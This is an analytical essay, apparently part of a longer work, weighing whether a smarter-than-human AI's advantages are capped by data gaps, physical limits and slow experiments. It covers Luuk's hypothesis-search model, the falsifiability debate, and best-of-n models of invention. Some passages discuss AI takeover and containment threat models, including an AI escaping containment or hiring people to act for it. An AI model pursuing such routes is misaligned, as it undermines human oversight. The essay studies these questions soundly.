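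For some questions, more of the same data doesn't help. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses gaps in data that remain however large the sample. In July 2025, 67.1% of households responded to the main US employment survey. If 60% of the respondents to a survey with that response rate say yes to some question, they make up about 40% of the whole sample. Anywhere from none to all of the 33% who didn't respond might also have said yes, so the true share lies somewhere between 40% and 73%. Surveying a million more households at the same response rate wouldn't narrow that range. Doing so would take either another kind of data, such as official records on the households that didn't respond, or an assumption about them.

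Medicine has the same problem, since nobody can observe how a patient who received treatment A would have done on treatment B. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI of the current kind will handle such gaps better than people do. Their argument shows that intelligence can't replace a missing observation. A smarter agent might still realise sooner that another record, one nobody had connected with the question, contains the answer, but it would then need access to that record, which intelligence doesn't guarantee.

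### What the known limits rule out

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider which limits would apply to any mind at all. They work mostly at Google DeepMind, and set a high bar for superintelligence. On nearly any problem, the system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. They describe even this system as neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and list six kinds of limit on it:

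| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals can't outrun light. Computing has a minimum energy cost and a maximum speed, and a finite space holds finite information. |
| Real time | If nobody can simulate a process well enough, an experiment on it takes as long as the process does. |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible to build with finite space and energy. Building the others takes time and materials. |
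| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit prediction and control. |
| Complexity theory | Some problems need impractical amounts of computing, at least in the worst case. |
| Logic | Some questions have no proof either way, and some have no program that always answers them. |

Present computers are far from the physical limits on computing. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine running on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, could therefore erase up to about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, far more than any present computer can with that power. The limits on experiments and building are much closer, and they overlap with Amodei's list.

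Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from their list of six limits whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. Such goals therefore meet the second condition for a rich domain, and Yudkowsky can accept all the limits without conceding that they rule out any of these goals.

They also think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together. People can copy a program along with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware, and let the copies share their experience. Several bottlenecks might still slow progress. One is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. For example, keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein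 and colleagues reply that if AI systems could do the research, and computing power and efficiency together grew about tenfold a year, a little over a year of growth would be enough to run 18 times as many of them. But they add that the extra AI researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

Another possible bottleneck is the "abstraction barrier". AI systems learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed. A model trained on the same amount of text, but limited to the science known before Newton, would probably not reason its way to general relativity. If that is right, a smarter agent can't acquire the facts we lack just by rearranging what we have written, and has to test new concepts through observation and experiment, which can go only as fast as the physical processes involved.

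### A model of search by experiment

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, gives this claim about experiments a mathematical form in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Luuk separates an agent's intelligence from its knowledge and from its control, meaning the actions its tools, permissions and physical access allow. A ruler of ordinary ability can do enormous harm through control alone. Archimedes, though brilliant, could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements that led to it.

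In the model, an agent faces a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. A share r of the pool is productive, so testing one of these brings an improvement. The agent's intelligence is its skill at choosing what to test, a number b between 0 and 1. With probability b the agent picks the best productive hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and succeeds with probability r. The chance that a test succeeds is therefore

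p = b + (1 − b)r.

An agent whose tests each succeed with probability p needs 1/p tests on average for each success. Because a test takes the same time for every agent, the speed-up of one agent over another is the ratio of their values of p.

Choosing well is most valuable where good hypotheses are rare. As r approaches 0, random picks almost never succeed, so the success rates of agents with b = 0.9 and b = 0.1 approach 0.9 and 0.1, and the smarter agent is 9 times as fast. At r = 0.5 the rates are 0.95 and 0.55, and it is only about 1.7 times as fast. At r = 1 every test succeeds and skill makes no difference.

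Luuk stresses that the speed-up can't exceed the ratio of the two values of b, however difficult the task. This is correct, but he chose 0.1 to represent ordinary ability and didn't measure it. If people's real skill were 0.009, the limit would be 100 instead of 9. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far people fall short of the best possible choice, which Luuk's model assumes from the start.

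Luuk also simulated six scenarios. Each has 100 real hypotheses, and the value of adopting one depends on which others the agent has adopted. Some can't be tested until the agent has confirmed others. In every scenario but the first, he adds three or nine useless hypotheses for each real one. A test takes 1 unit of time in a digital domain and 100 in a physical one. In two scenarios, safeguards such as a second person's approval slow the tests of ten important hypotheses, by a factor of 20 in the digital domain and 5 in the physical one. The agent starts with 70% of the knowledge in the first two scenarios and 10% in the others. The times below show how long the agent took to make every gain it could, averaged over 100 runs.

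| Scenario | Time at b = 0.1 | Time at b = 0.9 | Time at b = 1 | Speed-up, 0.9 over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, 3 useless per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with safeguards | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
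| Physical with safeguards | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The speed-ups run from 1.8 to 8.9, all below the ceiling of 9. An agent with b = 1, which Luuk calls an oracle, always makes the best available choice, but it still needs 902 units of time in the physical domain, against 9.4 in the digital one. Each physical test takes 100 units, so 902 units is about nine tests, almost the same number as in the digital domain. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the time Luuk assigned to each physical test. The simulation shows what follows if tests are slow. His evidence that they are slow comes from drug development, where making a molecule takes days or weeks, toxicity testing takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years.

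Safeguards shrink the smarter agent's advantage because they slow it down more. In the digital domain, they make the agent with b = 0.9 about five times slower and the agent with b = 0.1 only 1.6 times slower. The smarter agent wastes so little time on bad hypotheses that it spends most of its time waiting for approval.

Luuk argues that these results pose a dilemma for anyone who expects a sudden leap in AI's power. Such a leap requires both a large advantage and a short total time. The advantage is large only where good hypotheses are rare, but in physical research each necessary test is slow. He exempts purely digital domains, where good hypotheses can be rare and tests fast.

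### Inventing options and cheaper tests

Someone who thinks the world is rich can accept all of Luuk's algebra and question two of his assumptions. The first is that every hypothesis, and every link between hypotheses, is fixed before the run begins. Confirming one hypothesis can unlock others, so an agent's choices grow during a run, but no agent can come up with a kind of option that wasn't already in the pool. All the agents, from the oracle to one that picks almost at random, eventually end up with about the same total gain, and intelligence only affects how soon they get it. In the earlier notation, they all search the same list L. Yudkowsky's argument is about strategies in S that are missing from L, and how much these would add depends on how the values of unlisted options are distributed.

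The size of the hypothesis pool also matters. Luuk's weakest agent, with b = 0.0009, could in theory be 1,000 times slower than the agent with b = 0.9. In the digital scenario without safeguards it was only 77 times slower, because the pool held about a thousand hypotheses and the weak agent could try most of them. With a million useless hypotheses it could no longer do so, while the smarter agent would barely slow down.

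The other assumption is that a test always takes the same amount of time. Luuk calls this the strongest structural commitment of his model. He concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster, but replies that someone first has to develop and check the new method at the old speed. How much that delay matters depends on how many tests remain. Suppose it takes ten physical tests, or 1,000 units of time, to establish a method that shortens each test from 100 units to 10. For a project with nine tests left, developing the method raises the total time from 900 units to 1,090. With a thousand tests left, it cuts the total from 100,000 units to 11,000.

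Tests can also be more informative than Luuk allows. In the model, each test accepts or rejects a single hypothesis, but a well-designed experiment can rule out half the candidates at once. Luuk answers that his oracle already wastes no tests, so better experiments could only bring other agents closer to it. That holds as long as every gain needs its own confirmation, which he again assumes.

We could check both assumptions by comparing more and less capable agents that have the same laboratory, budget and permissions. Before the work starts, specialists would list every approach they consider possible. A fixed pool is a fair description of the field if the more capable agents succeed sooner but only with listed approaches, and not if they keep succeeding with unlisted ones. We would also record how many decisive experiments each agent needs and how long each one takes. On Luuk's assumptions,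 the total time should level off as ability rises, at the number of necessary tests multiplied by a constant time per test. If it keeps falling because the more capable agents devise quicker tests, the minimum time is lower than he assumes.

How much experiments limit the returns to intelligence probably differs from field to field. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 two decades later, so assuming a fixed cost would have been badly wrong, although lowering it took many people many years of engineering. Testing a drug against ageing is harder to speed up. The obvious shortcut is a blood test that predicts how long people will live, but checking its predictions requires waiting to see how long they do.

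## The case that the argument cannot be tested

Amodei, Luuk and others who cite physical limits think the argument from richness overstates what a smarter agent could do. Other critics object that the argument cannot be tested. Suppose a sceptic names things that would stop the agent, such as a slow experiment or a suspicious official, and a defender answers each time that a smarter agent would find a way. The defender can treat an agent's later success as confirmation and explain any failure by saying that the agent wasn't smart enough, so no result counts against the claim.

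A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed this as the mark of a scientific claim. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it, but "There is a black swan somewhere" is not, because someone who has found only white swans may have looked in the wrong places. The claim that a smarter agent has some winning strategy is also a claim that something exists, so failing to find the strategy would not refute it.

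### What the critics object to

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes this case most directly, in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who could neither explain it nor tell what it can't do. Newton might expect it to run forever without recharging, or wonder whether something that makes light without fire could also turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks we are in the same position with imagined future technology. Once it seems like magic, "anything one says about it is no longer falsifiable". When people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful a general AI will be, he replies that this is not an argument.

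Brooks's example of Newton and the iPhone closely resembles Yudkowsky's example of the medieval reader and the air conditioner, but they draw different lessons. Yudkowsky concludes that people in the Middle Ages could not have set a limit on what later centuries would achieve. Brooks warns against assuming that a technology we don't understand has unlimited power. Both lessons apply to Newton, who would have been wrong to rule out moving pictures and also wrong to expect the iPhone to make gold.

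Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, attacks a longer chain of reasoning in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He targets the scenario in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself until nobody can resist it. He compares worrying about this to string theory, a branch of physics known for being hard to test. He says the scenario is fun to think about and "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". He also calls this worry a religion for people who don't believe in God.

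The last four words of that quotation matter. Cegłowski accepts that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and says the smartest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as people. He calls this an empirical question that we don't know how to answer, so the claim is untested rather than untestable. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), which brought the talk to new readers that June, quotes the sentence without those four words.

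Another complaint is that defenders offer many routes to disaster and move to the next when a critic rebuts one. A claim can involve many routes to failure and still be testable. An aeroplane can fail in many ways, but engineers can test each part and count the crashes. Without comparable tests, a defender who offers twenty routes needs an argument for each, or some evidence about how often such routes succeed.

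The most recent version is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by three co-founders of the AI company Mechanize. It responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mainly to the claim that AIs trained by present methods will end up with alien motives. The three ask for a theory that predicts something about earlier systems, not for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable".

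Much of their essay has no bearing on richness. They argue, for example, that training a neural network resembles human learning more than it resembles evolution, and that the bad behaviour of today's chatbots looks human. Someone could accept all of that and still think that a perfectly well-meaning smarter agent would have strategies we can't list.

Some of their complaints also apply to the case for richness. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares explain their concepts through parables whose meaning is unclear, and much of the case for richness also rests on stories, such as *That Alien Message*. They object to theories that explain data only after the fact, and here the case for richness has a mixed record. Yudkowsky says that before AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes, he was telling critics that a superintelligence could do so, but it is unclear what he would have concluded if AlphaFold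 2 had failed.

Their demand for predictions about weaker systems applies best to this argument. If most real domains are rich, existing programs and people should quite often find strategies that experts on a domain had not listed. Researchers can test that prediction now, without a superintelligence.

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies to Barnett and colleagues paragraph by paragraph, again focusing mostly on motives. Against the charge that the book resembles theology, S.K. argues that anyone who rejects its conclusion must think either that ultrapowerful beings are impossible or that people can easily make them safe. But a critic can call the conclusion unsupported without believing it is false.

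### Replies to the charge

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* concedes that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem". MIRI tries to reduce this difficulty by stating problems mathematically, often for a machine with unlimited computing power, so that colleagues can identify specific errors. This exposes bad logic but doesn't test whether the premises are true of the world.

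MIRI also argues that how far we can rely on experiments depends on how much harm a failed one could do. Anyone can test an idea about sandcastles by building one. A test flight can kill the pilot, so engineers do more of the work on an aeroplane design in theory first. When the risk is human extinction, there may be no way to run the decisive experiment and learn from it. People then have to rely on argument, while still testing whatever they can.

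MIRI proposes judging these arguments by whether they work better when their conclusions are true than when they are false. You can call someone a clown whether they say that 2 + 2 = 4 or that 2 + 2 = 5, so the insult is no evidence about arithmetic. Showing that a statement implies 0 = 1 works only against 2 + 2 = 5. MIRI uses this standard against critics who dismiss AI risk because it looks like a cult, since true ideas can look odd too. Someone who considered only how rarely anyone saves a billion lives would have dismissed the plant breeder Norman Borlaug.

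The same standard counts against the phrase "a smarter agent would find a way". A defender can say it as easily about an unreachable goal as about a reachable one, so it is no evidence that a goal is reachable. Anyone can check a specific method, and MIRI sometimes names one. When Cegłowski pointed out that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not talk a cat into a carrier, MIRI answered that an AI with an Internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in.

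Cegłowski's other example was the Australian army, which went after emus with machine guns in the 1930s and lost. MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, and that people have gone from fighting rats with clubs to using traps, poison and birth control. This suggests that people's advantage over a pest grows as they learn more about it, which can be tested. But MIRI adds that we could probably engineer a disease to kill every rat if we weren't worried about side effects. Nobody has done this, so it is the kind of untested claim the critics complain about.

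Some defenders argue that falsifiability is symmetric. Suppose two people expect the same things from AI for the next five years and disagree only about what happens afterwards. No observation in those five years can favour either view, so if one is unfalsifiable relative to the other, both are. A sceptic who says that returns will flatten "somewhere above the human level" can also accommodate every new success by moving the level up.

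The symmetry holds only while the two views make the same predictions, and it doesn't make them equally probable. Someone who claims to understand intelligence well enough to be nearly certain of a distant outcome should usually be able to make distinctive predictions about the years before it. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month. Defenders answer that an endpoint is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. For example, we can predict that a strong chess program will win without being able to guess its moves, but we can do so because we have watched such programs win.

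Others reject the demand for a decisive test. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to Barnett and colleagues, agrees that arguments for a likely catastrophe are unfalsifiable but argues that this doesn't make them wrong. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay objects to counting only empirical evidence.

Probability theory allows evidence to support a claim without proving or refuting it, but it also imposes a rule. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

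P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

Our present confidence is an average of what it would be after each possible result, so if seeing a result would raise it, failing to see that result must lower it, at least a little. Anyone who becomes more confident in richness each time a machine does something surprising must therefore become less confident when machines search hard and find nothing. A defender who accepts only the first of these changes makes the mistake the critics describe.

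### Four claims to keep apart

How fair the charge is depends on what a defender is claiming. Four claims often get mixed up:

- An unforeseen strategy exists that would beat everything on our list.
- This domain is rich.
- A particular goal is reachable.
- Smarter agents will keep gaining.

The claim that **an unforeseen strategy exists** means, in the notation used earlier, that the highest V in S is greater than the highest V in L. One successful search confirms it, while failed searches lower its probability gradually. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a security system has an unlisted weakness, and that a team of testers would find such a weakness one time in ten. If one team fails, your probability falls from 50% to about 47%. If twenty teams fail independently, it falls to about 11%. Each failure multiplies the odds by 1 − d, where d is the chance that a team finds the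 weakness if there is one.

If d is zero, the odds never change. Strong uncontainability puts d close to zero, because it implies that people would not recognise the strategy even if they saw it. The critics are therefore right that as long as only people are searching, their failures are almost no evidence about strategies that only a smarter agent could recognise. More capable searchers would have a higher d. If they fail too, a defender can still claim that finding the strategy takes an even smarter agent, but then there is less reason to worry about the agents that exist now.

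**The claim that a domain is rich** can be refuted by a complete search or an easy proof of the limits we care about, because richness is relative to us. We can check today whether anyone has either. Arbital makes the claim even easier to satisfy by including problems that "could occupy rich domains so far as we know". The claim is then probably true of most real problems, because nobody has established the limits for most of them. But it is then mainly a statement about our ignorance, and we can't infer from it how much an agent would gain.

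The claim that almost all real domains are rich is harder to test than a claim about a single domain, because one domain that isn't rich wouldn't refute it and nobody has said how to count domains. Scoring Yudkowsky's probability of 1/3 would require a long series of superintelligences whose limits people had written down beforehand.

A well-tested law can refute the claim that a particular goal is reachable. Chemistry, for example, rules out turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) generalize this reasoning by considering an agent with arbitrarily high cognitive ability and arbitrarily large memory and computing power, bound only by physical law. They observe that whatever limits this agent also limits every weaker one. Someone defending the claim can then no longer appeal to a smarter agent, and has to dispute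 the law or propose a different method.

Changing the method is legitimate, but it changes the claim. Cegłowski points out that modern physics did fulfil the alchemists' dream of making gold, although he says the gold is radioactive. An alchemist who predicted that someone would make gold from a base metal was right, but one who expected to do it with the correct reagents or to get rich was wrong. To make such a prediction testable, we have to write down the goal, the permitted means and the acceptable cost before anyone tries.

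MIRI accepts a limit of the same kind in a footnote, where it says that all the computing power in the universe could not crack a 2048-bit key for RSA, a common form of encryption, by brute force. That rules out one way of reading an encrypted message, but an attacker could still steal the key.

We can test the claim that smarter agents will keep gaining by plotting what agents of different ability achieve with the same resources, provided the claim specifies a range of ability. A flat stretch would refute the claim for that range. It would not refute the claim that smarter agents will gain eventually, because the curve could start rising again beyond the most capable agent tested. Similarly, a steep stretch would not show that the curve keeps rising.

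The key issue for Yudkowsky in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is a related quantity, the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which measure how much better an AI gets at thinking when it spends its thinking on improving itself. In its reply to Cegłowski, MIRI lists five propositions and says that giving up any of them would make it much more sympathetic to his view. One is that more computing ability can feed back into self-improvement, with doubling times nearer to weeks than to years. This is unusually specific, but it is only a claim about what can happen, so a slow doubling in one AI project would not contradict it. "The first AI systems that do most AI research will double their ability within two months" would be much easier to test, though someone would still have to choose a measure of ability.

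Measuring in time also depends on AI improving gradually. Barnett and colleagues expect this, with AI systems passing through many intermediate stages at which, like Microsoft, they are hard to switch off but can't take over the world. At these stages, people can watch what happens and correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise the step at which an AI first becomes able to take over. If ability rises quickly near that step, there may be few measurements between the last harmless system and the first dangerous one. Even slow progress wouldn't fully remove the problem, because the last measurements before that step would still come from systems that couldn't take over.

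### Who has to prove what

Which side has the burden of proof depends on what the answer will be used for, though critics and defenders often each say it lies with the other.

An engineer planning for safety has to decide whether to pay for a precaution. Let p be the probability that an agent finds a harmful strategy that isn't on the engineer's list, D the damage if it does, and C the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. The precaution is worth paying for when

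pD > C, or equivalently p > C/D.

If the damage would be a thousand times the cost of acting, the engineer should act whenever p, the probability of harm, is above 0.1%. A forecaster who puts p at 5% will say that the harm probably won't happen, but can still agree with the engineer that acting is right.

Arbital's *Rich domain* applies this attitude to the design of AI. Because a smarter agent might exploit the smallest gap in our reasoning, the page recommends being conservative about which domains we treat as narrow and flagging every place where a design relies on a domain being narrow. This is a sensible rule for engineers, but it doesn't imply that the agent will find a gap, just as designing a bridge for an extreme load doesn't imply that the load will occur.

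Anyone who wants to rely on a limit therefore has to justify it, which is sometimes possible. Cegłowski recalls that before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction between nitrogen nuclei and burn the atmosphere. They couldn't test this safely, so they calculated the answer from laws they understood fairly well and found a satisfactory margin of safety. People who want to contain a smarter agent seldom have such laws to work from, and the agent may look for a way out.

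Someone who predicts that a smarter agent will achieve a certain goal needs reasons to think that the goal is reachable and that the agent will find a route in time, while someone who predicts that no agent ever will needs a law or a proof that rules it out. If neither has this support, both should give a probability somewhere in between. The lack of a proof that the goal is impossible is a poor reason to put that probability near 100%.

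The evidence a forecast needs also depends on how surprising it is. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but argues that AI transforming the world within a few decades is less extraordinary than it sounds. In an email published by Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he says that several of the broader analyses he relies on mostly serve to rebut the idea of "a giant burden of proof". His case concerns when such AI will arrive, so even if he is right, a forecaster still has to argue separately for how much that AI could achieve with the resources it has.

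Under the planning rule, if D includes trillions of future lives, C/D is so small that almost any story about a hidden strategy would justify almost any precaution, including precautions that contradict each other. Cegłowski calls such "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" the hallmark of AI alarmism. The rule helps only if the engineer has some reason for the value of p besides being unable to rule the story out.

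The evidence needed for p also depends on the precaution. MIRI argues for starting safety research early because little is lost if the problem turns out to be easy, and a lot is lost by starting late if it is hard. This works for research because the money spent is small compared with the possible damage. Halting AI development would sacrifice far more, including any benefits people would have had from it, so it needs a better-supported estimate of p.

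## Whether options nobody can list imply returns that stay high

Even if the argument from richness shows that we can't establish a limit on what a smarter agent could achieve, the actual limit may still be low. Tic-tac-toe is rich for a small child who can't search the game or prove anything about it, yet the best strategy only draws against a careful opponent.

The size of the search space doesn't settle whether extra ability keeps bringing returns either, because that depends on how common very good options are. The economist Paul Romer observed that a children's chemistry set allows more distinct mixtures than there are atoms in the universe. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, repeats a story that George Akerlof responded to such calculations at an early seminar by asking, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!", suggesting that most possible combinations are useless.

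### Taking the best of n options

A simple model illustrates this. An agent examines n options, learns exactly what each is worth, and takes the best. The values are independent draws from one distribution, and a more able agent gets through more options with the same resources. If F(x) is the chance that a single option is worth at most x, then

probability that the best option is worth at most x = F(x)^n,

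because all n options have to be worth at most x. The table gives the average value of the best option for three distributions.

| Options examined | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Standard normal | Pareto (exponent 2, minimum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 3.9 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 4.9 | 1,772 |

In the uniform case, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An agent that examines 100 options already gets within about 1% of the ceiling, so examining a million gains it almost nothing.

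The normal distribution (the bell curve) has no ceiling, but high values become rare so quickly that searching 10,000 times as many options only about doubles the best one's lead over the average. So even a proof that a domain has no ceiling wouldn't show that returns stay high.

In the Pareto case, the chance that an option is worth more than x is 1/x². An option ten times as valuable is a hundred times as rare, so searching a hundred times as many options multiplies the best value found by ten. Statisticians call this distribution heavy-tailed because the probability of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially.

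Jones proves that after K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. An agent therefore sets new records equally often in all three cases, about 5 times in the first hundred draws and 14 times in the first million. But the size of the improvement differs. In the uniform case, a new record halves the remaining distance to 1, on average. In the normal case, a new record adds only about 0.2 when the best so far is 4.9. In the Pareto case, the new record is on average twice the old one. So the fact that a smarter agent keeps finding better strategies isn't evidence of high returns until we know how much better those strategies are.

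### What inventions are worth

The values of inventions do seem to have a heavy tail, at least when measured in money. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, examined citations of European and American patents, surveys in which Dutch and British patent holders estimated what their patents were worth, and Harvard University's income from patent licences. Most of the values roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value has a bell curve, but very large values are more common than that distribution predicts. They estimated the tail's exponent at about 0.7 for money and between 3 and 5 for citations, compared with 2 in the Pareto example above. A lower exponent means more very large values.

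These estimates imply very different returns in the best-of-n model. Searching a hundred times as many options multiplies the best value by about 3 if the exponent is 4, and by about 700 if it is 0.7. An exponent below 1 also implies an infinite average, which can't be true because no patent is worth more than the world economy. The tail has to end somewhere, and economists still disagree about whether a lognormal describes it better. People also rarely patent their worst ideas, so we can't learn from patent data how many useless options an agent would have to go through.

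Jones draws the opposite conclusion from the number of patents. If ideas came from a Pareto distribution, each improvement would raise productivity by the same percentage on average, so a constant number of improvements a year would keep the economy growing at a constant rate. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But by 2019 the US patent office was granting 390,000 a year, including those to foreign inventors, and economic growth had not risen to match. Jones infers that typical ideas are small and come from a thin-tailed distribution, so growth needs ever more of them. He acknowledges that legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent, but a count of "breakthrough" patents, whose text is new and resembles that of later patents, also rose more than twentyfold over the 20th century.

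Both findings could be right, because income and technical merit are different measures. A slightly better product can take a whole market, which would make the income from inventions far more unequal than the improvements themselves.

Jones also shows how a thin tail could still allow steady growth. If we can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. Suppose their values follow an exponential distribution, where each fixed step up in value divides the number of better options by the same factor. The best value then grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, and so in proportion to N. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 increases the number of recipes from about a million to about a trillion, but only roughly doubles the best value. Someone also has to evaluate the recipes to find the best one. Jones assumes that researchers keep up, whereas in an earlier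 model by Martin Weitzman, our capacity to process ideas limits growth. A smarter agent would gain most from combinations if it could dismiss most of the bad ones without trying them.

### Drug candidates

Drug discovery comes close to the best-of-n model. In docking, a program estimates how well each molecule in a virtual library would bind to a protein, and chemists then make and test some of the top scorers. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a library of 7 million molecules with one of 2.6 billion, for a receptor protein that responds to cannabis-like compounds. The larger library had about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules and yielded more potent ones. Some of its hits activated or suppressed the receptor at very low concentrations, while none from the smaller library had a measurable effect of either kind. But the chemists tested only 34 molecules from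 the smaller library, too few for a reliable comparison.

The 2024 review *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* reports that docking scores improve with the logarithm of library size. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes ten times as many molecules, as it would with a thin tail. A docking score is a rough estimate of binding energy, and binding strength rises exponentially with that energy. If the scores were accurate, each tenfold increase in the library would multiply binding strength by a constant factor, as in the Pareto case. So the same molecules can have a thin tail in energy and a heavy tail in binding strength, though neither quantity measures how many patients a drug would help.

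The review also warns that larger libraries contain more artefacts, which are molecules that score well because of flaws in the scoring method. The best-of-n model leaves this out because the agent sees each option's true value. If values are standard normal and the agent sees only estimates, with independent errors of the same spread, the option that looks best out of a million is worth about 3.4 on average, compared with 4.9 when the agent sees true values. Unless the agent's judgement also improves, searching more options makes it overestimate its pick by more.

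### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate that progress in computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They divide the rate of progress by the number of researchers, and find that this ratio has fallen sharply across industries, products and firms. On their figures, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

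We can't infer from rising research effort which kind of tail ideas have, because it is compatible with both Pareto and exponential distributions. Even with a Pareto distribution, ideas better than the best so far become rarer as the best one improves. If the exponent is 2 and the number of ideas examined grows by 4% a year, the best idea improves by only about 2% a year. It would improve more and more slowly if the number of researchers stopped growing. With an exponential distribution, the best idea's percentage growth would fade towards zero even if research effort kept growing by 4% a year.

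Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each chip idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose by a factor of about 64,000 between 1971 and 2014, rather than falling by a factor of 18. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues do measure ideas by a fixed amount, in years of life saved. They concede that their definition is convenient and that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Whether exponential growth is getting harder is still a reasonable question, but Guzey and colleagues are right that the answer doesn't show we are running out of ideas in the ordinary sense.

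Later studies separate finding ideas from profiting from them. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses records of all US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose over most of that period. In the 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s about 39% more. These are associations within firms and may not be causal. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth also stayed fairly steady, while other influences on growth weakened. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, in the magazine Asterisk, suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and if a few patents hold most of the value, the number of patents is a poor measure of their total value. Their measures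 of citations and breakthroughs also rose relative to spending, which partly addresses this problem.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) find that the return on an extra dollar of research in US manufacturing has doubled since the 1970s. They also infer that new products make rivals' older ones obsolete faster. A firm can then earn more from research while the economy as a whole gains less, because part of the firm's profit is a competitor's loss.

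The two accounts have different implications for AI that works as a researcher. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy for slow growth is more researchers, and perhaps better ones, which AI could supply. If the obstacle lies elsewhere, as Fort and colleagues suggest, adding researchers would do less.

These studies compare larger and smaller research efforts by people of roughly similar ability, so none of them measures returns to intelligence directly. A forum post, *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, adds that people get better at finding ideas, and that growth depends on the balance between this improvement and the increasing difficulty. Growth has accelerated over the long run of history, which suggests that the improvement has usually outpaced the increase in difficulty.

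### Where the model fails

A better agent examines more options and also thinks of better ones, which can matter more. If the options' values are normally distributed, raising their average by one standard deviation lifts the expected best of 10,000 from 3.9 to 4.9 standard deviations above the original average. Without that improvement, reaching 4.9 would take a hundred times as many options.

Language models show something similar when they try a problem many times. Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how many problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. When plotted against the logarithm of k, the curves for models in the same family had similar slopes but were shifted left or right. On those tasks, a better model therefore solved about as many problems as a weaker one given some fixed multiple of the attempts.

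Better choices can also save work when the list of options is fixed, like the pool of hypotheses in Luuk's model. Chemists usually care about only the top 0.01% or 0.001% of a docking library, and *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* describes methods that find most of these molecules while docking only a fraction of the library. A perfect method would dock only the top molecules. The search would then be 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, but the best molecule in the library would be no better.

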